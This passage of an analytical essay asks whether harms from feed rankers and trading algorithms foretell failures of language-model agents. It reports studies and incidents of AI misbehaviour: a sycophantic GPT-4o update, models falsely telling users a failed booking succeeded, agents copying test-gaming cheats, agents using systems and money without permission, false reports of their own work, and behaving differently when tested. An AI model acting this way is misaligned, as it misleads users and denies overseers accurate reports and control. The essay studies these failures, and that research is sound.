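There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. The 14.75% comes from the week when the clips were running, so it includes people's direct reactions to them. The researchers didn't observe the model's internal estimates, so the case for learning rests mainly on the effects that persisted afterwards and on changes in the feeds. Someone who starts staying up later for any reason also produces different data, so the later nights may have caused some of the changes in the feeds. As the theory predicts, users with a moderate amount of celebrity content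 beforehand responded most, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

Luo and colleagues also can't rule out that the clips simply made people fonder of the app, though they point out that viewing of live broadcasts, which a different part of the app handles, didn't change. They didn't measure sleep or well-being, so we don't know whether people were glad of the better feed or tired and annoyed the next day.

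Still, the experiment was well run, and nobody designing the campaign wanted its result. The app's ranking formula rewarded viewing and gave sleep no weight, so the app used any new information about users' tastes to get them to watch more. This didn't require the recommender to have a goal of defeating the campaign.

The experiment is also relevant to the American settlement. Meta's timed pauses will produce new data on when teenagers leave and what brings them back, and a ranker that still optimizes engagement could learn from it. The overnight block is safer in this respect because a feed can't keep someone watching while the app is closed.

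### Why markets recovered faster

Everyone could see the flash crash. A price of one cent for Accenture was obviously wrong, and regulators could get records of every trade. Harm from a social media feed is harder to notice because each person sees a different feed, and people disagree about how much anger or celebrity gossip it should contain. Outsiders learned what Facebook's staff knew mainly because Haugen took the files with her.

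The crash's speed was frightening, but it also made the cause easier to identify, because only so many things can make prices fall and recover within half an hour. Depression develops over years, alongside family trouble, school and much else, and the companies' lawyers could always point to one of these as the cause.

Damage is also much easier to reverse in a market, where an exchange can void a trade and return the shares to their owner. Meta can't undo the harm to a 20-year-old who has spent years comparing herself with filtered photographs.

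Brokers, funds and exchanges had reason to fix the market because they all suffer when investors stop trusting prices. By contrast, a social media platform earns money from the same engagement that may be harming its users, and each user's loss is usually too small or too uncertain to sue over. Algorithmic collusion looks more like social media in this respect, since each German driver lost only about 2 euros per tank of fuel.

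Incentives don't explain everything, though, since Facebook was slow even to stop counting angry reactions, which cost it nothing.

### Whether institutions will adapt in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society only as fast as organizations adopt it, which is usually slowly. They expect this to give courts, regulators and companies time to notice problems and respond, as they did with earlier technologies. They want governments to invest more in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, than in preventing one imagined catastrophe.

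The market reforms fit this view well, because regulators acted within weeks and corrected their own mistakes. Social media feeds fit it less well. The full set of changes under the settlement will come more than five years after the first press reports about Instagram and teenagers, and some of the changes only have to last five years. Institutions did adapt, but too late for many of the people affected. A child who was 11 in 2021 will be nearly an adult by the time all the changes are in place.

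People who worry about advanced AI also argue that none of these systems ever resisted correction. A trading program can't keep trading when the exchange stops matching its orders, and a ranker gets no information about engineers' plans to change its weights. The delays came from managers protecting engagement, lawyers filing appeals, and experts disagreeing about the evidence. The record of correcting these passive programs is weak evidence about correcting a system that can foresee the correction and has a reason to avoid it.

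That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it cuts both ways.

If people caused the delays, the slow repair of the feeds is not evidence that optimizing systems resist correction. The sleep-reminder experiment is an intermediate case, because the recommender didn't resist the campaign but made it work against its own purpose.

### Circuit breakers for AI agents

Some researchers want safeguards like the stock market's in place before AI agents trade with each other on a large scale. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that AI able to do everything people routinely do might first emerge from a network of agents, none of which has that ability alone. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze them, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. Testing each agent separately could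 miss what the group can do.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the market where the agents interact, safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. The market's rules should prevent "runaway dynamics" and make it possible to hold someone accountable. The agents would work in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and people would check their output before it affected anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any single measure to be enough, so they rely on the layers failing for different reasons, which would let one layer catch problems that got past the others.

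A circuit breaker would fit among the market's rules, but someone would have to choose its trigger. A stock exchange can use the price. For agents, the trigger might be a sudden jump in spending, messages or the number of new agents that existing ones create, but nobody has decades of data on what is normal.

The history of financial circuit breakers offers some guidance for a rule that halts AI agents. When agents depend on each other, the rule should stop them all at the same time, because pausing only some trading in August 2015 made prices harder to judge. It should block an absurd order outright, since the Citigroup trader could click past a warning. Agents that learn may learn to stay just below the threshold for a halt, or to rush their business through before one, so the people who run the market would need to keep revising the rule.

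Stopping the agents is also disruptive, and more so as people come to rely on them. A 15-minute halt in share trading is a nuisance, but a halt in ordering hospital supplies could be dangerous unless staff can take over the work.

The hardest part of halting AI agents may be finding a place to put the switch. Trading halts work in US share markets because every exchange has to obey them. Agents that send email, browse websites and pay with ordinary accounts don't pass through a single point where they could all be stopped. The separate environment that Tomašev and colleagues propose would create one, but it would also keep the agents away from much of the work that companies want them to do.

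## Whether language models and agents show the same failures

If feeds and markets fail because of mechanisms that any optimizing system shares, the same faults should appear in newer systems that are built differently. Language models are a reasonable test because they write text instead of ranking posts, one model can do many kinds of work, and companies now run them as agents that act for long periods with little supervision. Language models that set prices have already shown one of the same faults by overcharging, much as simpler programs had.

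### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The last stage of GPT-4o's training was reinforcement learning. The model wrote responses, each response received scores from several reward signals, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measured qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Each signal had a weight, as reactions did in Facebook's ranking formula. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

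Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.5 on expected thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have no weight, training favors the frank reply. If they have 40% of the weight, the frank reply scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.72. With these numbers, training favors the flattering reply once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though no signal rewards flattery as such.

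OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It thought the new signal and other changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so we can't tell how much of the problem they caused.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had expert testers chat with the model, checked for safety problems and tried the update on a small number of users. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. The automated results looked good and the users seemed to like the new model, but some of the expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch sycophancy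 because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used as a reward in training.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

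This is a clear case of a proxy producing behavior its owner didn't want. OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the model was misaligned with the company's intentions as well as with users' longer-term interests. The problem was also much easier to fix than Facebook's ranking, because anyone could spot flattery in an ordinary conversation and OpenAI could return to the old model.

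In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people come to regret being flattered. But a system trained on long-term satisfaction can also score higher by changing what its users find satisfying, as the simulated recommenders did.

OpenAI also describes a way to use people's reactions without training on them. AI judges look through old conversations for places where the user's mood got worse, then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. The judges use mood only to find where to look, so the model gets no reward for improving the user's mood.

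### Training on simulated users' approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly this kind of training could go. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model that is very weak by today's standards, on conversations in which other language models played the users. After each round, training made replies that earned a thumbs-up more likely and those that earned a thumbs-down less likely. The researchers point out that companies train recommenders in much the same way, by repeatedly deploying and retraining them or by using simulated users.

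In one setting, a user asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, people who used the model as a therapist wanted encouragement for drug use, violence or theft, and the model learned to give it. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

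Even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

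This result weakens one objection to Stuart Russell's story, that the gain from learning tricks for particular users would be too small to distinguish from noise. A language model has an easier task than a ranker, since it can read what a person has written. The researchers wrote signs of gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable users, so their experiment shows that a model can exploit such signs, but we don't know how often real people show them so clearly.

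The study is weaker evidence for the rest of Russell's claim, that systems gain by changing people. In the therapy and political conversations, the model replied only once, so it could not earn later rewards from a user it had changed. The closest match was a setting in which users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as starting to smoke, and rated the model again after deciding. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. But the simulated users always had a good experience when they did, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

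### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on the results of a contest instead of thumbs ratings. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another language model, playing 20 different people, compared two messages on the same subject and picked the winner. Training made the small models more likely to write messages like the winner. In the version shown below, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o judged how many messages had various faults.

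| Fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages harm | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Even after training, Qwen posted less disinformation than Llama had before training. Llama's disinformation fell by 29%, while its posts became more popular.

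The gains in popularity were modest. Qwen's trained version won 57.5% of its social media contests against the untrained one, where 50% would mean no improvement. The paper's summary pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. Llama's own rise in disinformation was slightly larger, at 26.2%, so correcting the mismatch doesn't make the result less worrying.

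Some of the faults were small. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the news article had said at least 78. El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions, and these people preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether false claims were the reason.

The audience in these contests mostly couldn't check the facts, so the proxy left out accuracy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute eventually declines if it competes with the proxy for the same resources. Accuracy and popularity don't always compete, though, and training was short, which may be why Llama improved on both.

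A related fault appears when agents can see their own score, such as an account balance. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, found that reinforcement learning can make a model try to raise the displayed number even when this harms its real task, including in kinds of work it hadn't trained on.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see each other's work. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of these agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

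Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong and rejected correct code. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent wrote code designed to pass it. In most experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted the code.

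| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Many agents cheated after learning what the proxy was from a single sentence. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen an example. With an empty record and without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

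Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats on the main problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, an average relative increase of about 40% a round. This is the same kind of growth as in the Amazon price loop, though it must slow as fewer honest agents remain.

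Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. About 21 agents per network (11%) cheated, but only six of them were next to the planted cheater. The others may have reacted to seeing honest agents fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated when six teammates had submitted honest code that failed, while none did when the record was empty.

The comparison between neighbors is observational, and agents with cheating neighbors may differ in other ways. The teams provide stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

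Some results were more reassuring. None of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks cheated. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating on the first problem reached 12% instead of 30%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it is too early to credit one company's methods.

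As with the flash crash, testing each program separately would have missed the problem in these experiments. A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have expected about 7% of agents to cheat. But the trading programs affected each other through prices and kept following their own rules, while Vaid's agents changed their behavior after reading an example, which a one-line pricing rule can't do. In this respect the agents are more like the users of a social network, who pick up a tone from the posts they see.

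It is less clear how much cheating spreads outside the laboratory, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which OpenAI agents shared ideas on a message board and bad behavior seems to have spread among them. It adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. This makes it hard to tell how much the board spread cheating and how much it attracted agents already inclined to cheat, a difficulty the early studies of YouTube also had.

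### What recommenders never did

Unlike a feed ranker, an agent can act outside a single app, and some agents have gone well beyond their instructions. OpenAI started publishing such cases after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by mid-October. In some of them, agents used data, money and computer systems without permission.

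In two of these cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was ethical or allowed, and then went ahead. Williams and colleagues found that training can distort a model's written reasoning until it justifies whatever earned a reward, so this reasoning may not show why the agent acted or whether it knew the action was wrong.

Agents have also made false reports. In the most recent of the 19 cases, from October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. A recommender leaves records that people can misread, but it doesn't write an account of its own work. Companies increasingly depend on agents' accounts of their work because agents produce far more than people can check.

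Perhaps the most troublesome difference is that models sometimes seem to recognize when they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model it tested, and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models recognizing the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limit of its analysis the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes.

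A recommender system's ranker cannot recognize a live test, so platforms could take good results at face value. If agents behave better when they recognize a test, their good results are harder to trust, possibly including Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiments.

The incidents look less sinister given that many happened during tests in which developers had deliberately switched off some usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That suggests such cases are rare in its records, though an earlier search had missed one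 of the four.

Nobody has a reliable count of these failures across the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 21 incidents from Anthropic's published documents and three from OpenAI's in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The difference probably reflects what each company had published more than how its models behave. METR warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much more severe incidents.

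METR also gave an outside opinion on Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. The reviewers had much less confidence in the safeguards and the training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but the reviewers say its feedback did not change their conclusions.

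### An old fault behind the new behavior

These incidents may still have a familiar cause. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded successful cheating. If a scoring program fails to detect a cheat, the agent is still rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat the same way again. Forlini notes that in one of OpenAI's cases an automatic grader did not consistently flag the agent's bad behavior. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, likewise told Scientific American that such behavior comes from an older problem in machine learning.

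The agents' circumstances were also similar. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents behaved worst when given a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and computing power to attempt it. Vaid's agents faced a set of tests that no honest solution could fully pass. In both cases, an agent under pressure to score well had little to gain by following the rules.

Scientific American reports that some agents in the UK institute's tests exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended, so impossible tasks aren't the whole explanation. OpenAI's more general explanation is that the persistence that makes long-running agents useful also gives them more chances to do something unwanted. The company paused internal access to one such model after seeing behavior that its existing tests had missed.

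### How well the older cases predicted this

The prediction about proxies has held up best. Approval, popularity and passing tests are easier to measure than honesty or good work, and training on each of them has produced behavior that the developers didn't want. This is good evidence for claim (b), that the mechanism doesn't depend on how clever the system is. It is weaker evidence for the analogy with feeds, because Goodhart's law is older than social media and predicts the same thing.

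There is much less evidence that language models earn more reward by changing their users' preferences. This can happen with simulated users, but none of these studies followed real people long enough to find out whether a deployed chatbot had learned to change their preferences.

The prediction about interaction was partly right. Groups of agents do misbehave in ways that tests of single agents miss. But the cheating in Vaid's experiments spread by imitation, which the flash crash gave no reason to expect. Anyone who had prepared only for runaway feedback between fixed rules would not have been ready for it.

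OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, but it has been slower to correct other failures. In October it disclosed four incidents from June, three of which it hadn't learned of until August or September. OpenAI hadn't noticed these incidents, whereas managers at Facebook knew about a harm and kept the ranking as it was. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) sets out a voluntary procedure for disclosing such cases. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

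The analogy with recommender systems and trading algorithms didn't help predict whether advanced AI would give false reports or recognize when it was being tested. Both require a system that can represent its own situation and describe it to people, which rankers and trading programs can't do. These are arguably the failures that matter most for keeping control of advanced AI.

This is also an imperfect test of the analogy, because researchers were looking for these failures and often built settings that would reveal them. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' study were designed to reward bad advice, and Vaid's problems had no honest way to pass. Cases where a failure was possible but didn't appear are therefore informative. In two such cases, Llama's posts became more accurate and Claude Opus 5.5 reported every faulty test. The pressure to exploit a proxy seems to be general,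 but whether a system exploits one depends on the system and the task.

### What feeds and markets are still useful for

The older cases are now largely redundant for questions about how an agent will behave, because researchers can experiment on agents directly. To test whether agents will exploit a flawed measure, for example, they can give thousands of agents the same task, change one line of the instructions and count how many exploit it. Nobody could do that with the traders of May 2010, and outsiders still can't do it with Facebook's ranker.

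The evidence on how language models affect whole societies is weaker than the best evidence on feeds and fuel prices, which comes from real users and customers. El and Zou used one language model playing 20 characters to simulate voters and social media users. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for less than a week, and OpenAI's account includes no measurement of its effects on people.

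The experiment on X suggested that switching off a feed's algorithm may not undo its effects. A chatbot that had influenced people for years might likewise leave lasting changes in their habits, friendships or beliefs. An experiment that took the chatbot away for a few weeks could then find no effect, even if its influence had been large.

The timing of research therefore matters. The best experiments on feeds came when few people were still unaffected by them, but personal agents are new enough that a company or government could give them to some randomly chosen people before others and measure what changes.

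## What carries over to far more capable agents

Anyone forecasting AI far more capable than today's has to reason from existing systems. Language models resemble such AI more closely than feed rankers or trading programs do, but reasoning from them is still reasoning by analogy. The strength of the analogy depends more on why the known case turned out badly than on how many features the two cases share.

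### How an analogy supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument by analogy. The source resembles the target in some known ways and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Here the source is a feed ranker, the target is a far more capable general agent, and the further feature is harm that nobody wanted.

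In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments from analogy in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The terms for sorting the rows come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Known similarities are the positive analogy, and known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is the set of facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The table below assumes that companies keep training agents roughly as they do now.

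| Analogy | Feed ranker | Far more capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | A company trains it to score well on something measurable | The same |
| Negative | It can only choose and order posts | It can write code, send messages and spend money |
| Neutral | Engineers can change its goal without resistance | Unknown |
| Neutral | It causes harm that nobody wanted | Unknown, and the point in dispute |

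Counting the similarities between feeds and agents is not a reliable way to judge whether they will be alike in another respect, because there is no rule for what counts as one property and many similarities are irrelevant. John Stuart Mill favored counting, and thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they will agree in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an absurd example of an irrelevant similarity, from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but nobody would expect line segments of the same length to do so. Similarly, feeds and agents both run on expensive chips in large data centers, but that is little reason to expect them to be alike in other ways.

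A difference between two cases can strengthen an inference from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars 3.5 billion years ago was warmer, and so less like Antarctica than Mars is today, but it is the better candidate because cold makes life harder. So knowing only that an agent is unlike a social media feed doesn't tell us whether it is safer or more dangerous.

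Paul Bartha, another philosopher, sets two conditions for a good analogy. The known similarities must be clearly linked to the further feature in the source, and we must have reason to think the same kind of link could hold in the target. A critical difference violates the second condition. For example, physicists once modeled heat on the flow of fluids, but Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, isn't conserved.

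The argument about proxies meets both conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model explains why an optimizer uses up what its proxy omits, and Facebook's weight for angry reactions is a real example of a badly chosen proxy. The sycophantic GPT-4o shows that a language model can have a similar problem. The argument from feeds that AI will resist being switched off fails the first condition, because no feed or trading program has ever resisted, so any reason to expect resistance from agents must come from elsewhere.

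Bartha claims only that a good analogy makes a conclusion worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he reasoned that they might also attract lightning. He wrote "Let the experiment be made" rather than treating the list as proof.

### Checking the steps that may differ

Often nobody can run the experiment. The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* examines what to do in that case, and Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* explains the basic difficulty. We need to know that the target works in the same way as the source before we can rely on the source as a guide, but if we knew how the target works, we wouldn't need the source.

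Steel's solution is to compare the two cases only at steps where an important difference is likely and some evidence about both is available. His main example is aflatoxins, a group of poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers can't ethically feed them to people to find out which animal is the better guide, so they compared how the three species break the poisons down. The first stage was similar in all of them. In the second, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better model, and the researchers learned this without tracing the whole process in humans. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) describes this method as similar in approach to older accounts of analogy, but more detailed.

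Harm from a proxy can be broken into similar steps:

1. A company chooses something measurable to stand in for what it wants.
2. Training finds behavior that raises the measure.
3. Something that the measure leaves out gets worse.
4. People notice.
5. They change the system.

The first step should be much the same for advanced agents, because the companies that build them will still need something to measure. Researchers have already tested the second and third steps in experiments on language models. In one, training on simulated users' approval taught a model to encourage drug use. These experiments serve a similar purpose to the aflatoxin researchers' laboratory studies of human cells, which they used in place of living people.

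A far more capable agent is most likely to differ in the last two steps, because it might hide the harm or obstruct the repair. Feeds provide no evidence about either possibility, but today's agents provide a little, since some have filed false reports about their own work.

Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system people are trying to predict. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first almost everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented machines instead of hiring their neighbors. Poorer villagers lost wages, along with the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to keep workers loyal. A forecast based on the first results would have been wrong within a few years. Similarly, the record of correcting feeds and markets comes from a time when people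 staffed the courts, regulators and newspapers. If agents take over much of that work, the record may no longer be a good guide.

### How far one case should move a belief

Evidence supports a view to the extent that it was more likely if the view is true than if it is false. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that optimizers in general tend to go wrong. If they do, harm from feeds is 90% likely. If they don't, there is still a 60% chance that feeds do harm for some other reason.

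Imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what this person knew before hearing about feeds. Optimizers tend to go wrong in 300 of them, and feeds do harm in 270 of those 300. In the other 700 worlds, feeds do harm in 420. The person then learns that feeds do harm, which leaves 690 worlds. Optimizers tend to go wrong in 270 of these, or 39%. The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' theorem, is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

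If the evidence is solid, it raises the belief modestly, from 30% to 39%. How much it rises depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 90 to 60. Scholars who blame the companies are in effect disputing this ratio. If the pursuit of profit makes harm from feeds 90% likely whether or not optimizers in general go wrong, the ratio is one and the belief stays at 30%.

Harms that made no money for a system's owner are better evidence about whether optimizers tend to go wrong. Facebook's user activity didn't fall when the company stopped counting angry reactions in ranking posts, so profit is a poor explanation for why it had counted them for years. Suppose such a case has a 50% chance of occurring if optimizers tend to go wrong and a 20% chance otherwise. That case alone would raise the probability that they do from 30% to 52%. One badly chosen ranking weight could therefore be stronger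 evidence about optimizers than a much larger harm that was profitable.

Looking at more feeds adds little evidence. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all sell advertising and rank by similar methods, so if one of them does harm, the others probably do too. Treating them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with the ratio of 90 to 60, would give 59%, which is too high. The runaway book price on Amazon adds more evidence than another feed would, because neither advertising nor engagement can explain it.

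People can also count the same evidence twice. Someone who already had social media feeds in mind when settling on 30% can't use them again to get to 39%. This is a version of the philosophical problem of old evidence. It is a risk here because most people had read about social media for years before they formed an opinion on advanced AI.

### The optimizers that nobody cites

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the presentation of an analogy "is always partisan" because advocates highlight similarities and critics highlight differences. People also choose which cases to mention. Lists of warning signs about AI include the flash crash and YouTube's recommender but leave out the many optimizing programs that never made the news because nothing went wrong. Russell himself mentions some of these in *Human Compatible* when he describes how common it is to build machines that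 pursue a fixed objective. His examples include the control systems of jumbo jets and insulin pumps, which mostly work well.

The omission matters because a few famous failures are likely to exist whatever the true failure rate. Suppose 200 optimizers are in wide use and each has a 2% chance of failing badly enough to become famous. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If each has a 10% chance, it is practically 100%. An author looking for an example will almost certainly find one at either rate, so finding one is very weak evidence about which rate is correct. A full count would be much stronger evidence, since we would expect about four failures at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one.

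Days when nothing went wrong count as evidence, just as systems where nothing went wrong do. The stock market was under similar strain on August 9, 2011, but few people have heard of that day because prices didn't collapse.

Counting every optimizer would also be misleading. An insulin pump controls blood sugar, which is very close to what doctors and patients care about. Feeds and agents learn from clicks, ratings and test results, which are much looser measures of what people care about, so the failure rate among systems of this kind could be far higher. Some apparent successes are also failures that outsiders haven't discovered, as Facebook's weight for angry reactions was until Frances Haugen released the files. A 2% failure rate is also reassuring only if people can recover from the failures.

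### Russell's step from weak systems to strong ones

Russell writes that social media feeds give an "inkling" of the danger from advanced AI. He says their algorithms aren't particularly intelligent but have done enormous political damage, then adds, "Now imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do."

In its strongest form, the argument from these systems sets a lower limit on harm. If a few lines of code with the wrong objective can do this much harm, a more capable system with the wrong objective should do at least as much. Research on the poison aflatoxin contains a similar argument. After exposure, human cells had more of a certain kind of DNA damage than rats did, so the cancer risk in rats may be a lower limit for the risk in people.

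Russell expects this because, in what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine an objective, and the machine counts as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve it. A more intelligent machine is therefore better at achieving its objective, even if the objective is wrong. He traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had watched a program learn to play checkers far better than the man who wrote it. In 1960, Wiener warned that if we can't effectively interfere with a machine, we need to be quite sure we have given it the purpose we really want.

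Russell could be wrong about feeds and fascism without undermining this argument, because it depends on what optimizing means rather than on what happened to voters. It also gives a reason, which the analogy alone does not, to think that more capability strengthens the mechanism. But unlike the toxicologists, who had measurements from both species, Russell asks his readers to imagine the second case. The few available comparisons between weaker and stronger systems are mixed. In Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, the extra changes in users appeared only with the more accurate recommenders. In the pricing experiments, however, GPT-5.2's profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's.

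The standard model may also leave out some dangers. In a newsletter on *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah points to the "inner alignment" problem, in which a system that learns from experience ends up with a different goal from the one its designers trained it on. Choosing the right objective wouldn't prevent this. Feeds provide little evidence about the problem, because most of their harms can be explained more simply by what companies told the systems to predict and reward.

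### Recommenders as a testing ground

Vendrov and Nixon treat recommenders mainly as practice for working on far more capable AI. They argue that making recommenders serve people's real values would help us do the same for those systems, because the two tasks share several technical problems.

Recommenders have to withstand skilled attackers, including intelligence agencies that try to influence elections. They also have to infer complicated wishes from poor data, since someone who wants to get fit or spend more time with friends produces thousands of clicks but very few clear statements of that wish. Because billions of people use these systems, researchers can find out quickly whether an idea works, which they can't do with experiments on toy problems.

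This case doesn't require feeds to be doing terrible damage. In a note added in 2021, Vendrov and Nixon conceded that the evidence for specific harms was weak and speculative, but said their main argument didn't strongly depend on it. They guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of it for advanced AI, though they could imagine the true figure being 0.1% or 90%.

The first risk is false confidence. If recommenders became considerate and reliable, people might trust AI with more and more decisions, even though the techniques behind that success could stop working above some level of capability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the same warning about present-day safety techniques in general. Companies could also misuse better control over recommenders, for example by increasing the anger in a feed instead of reducing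 it.

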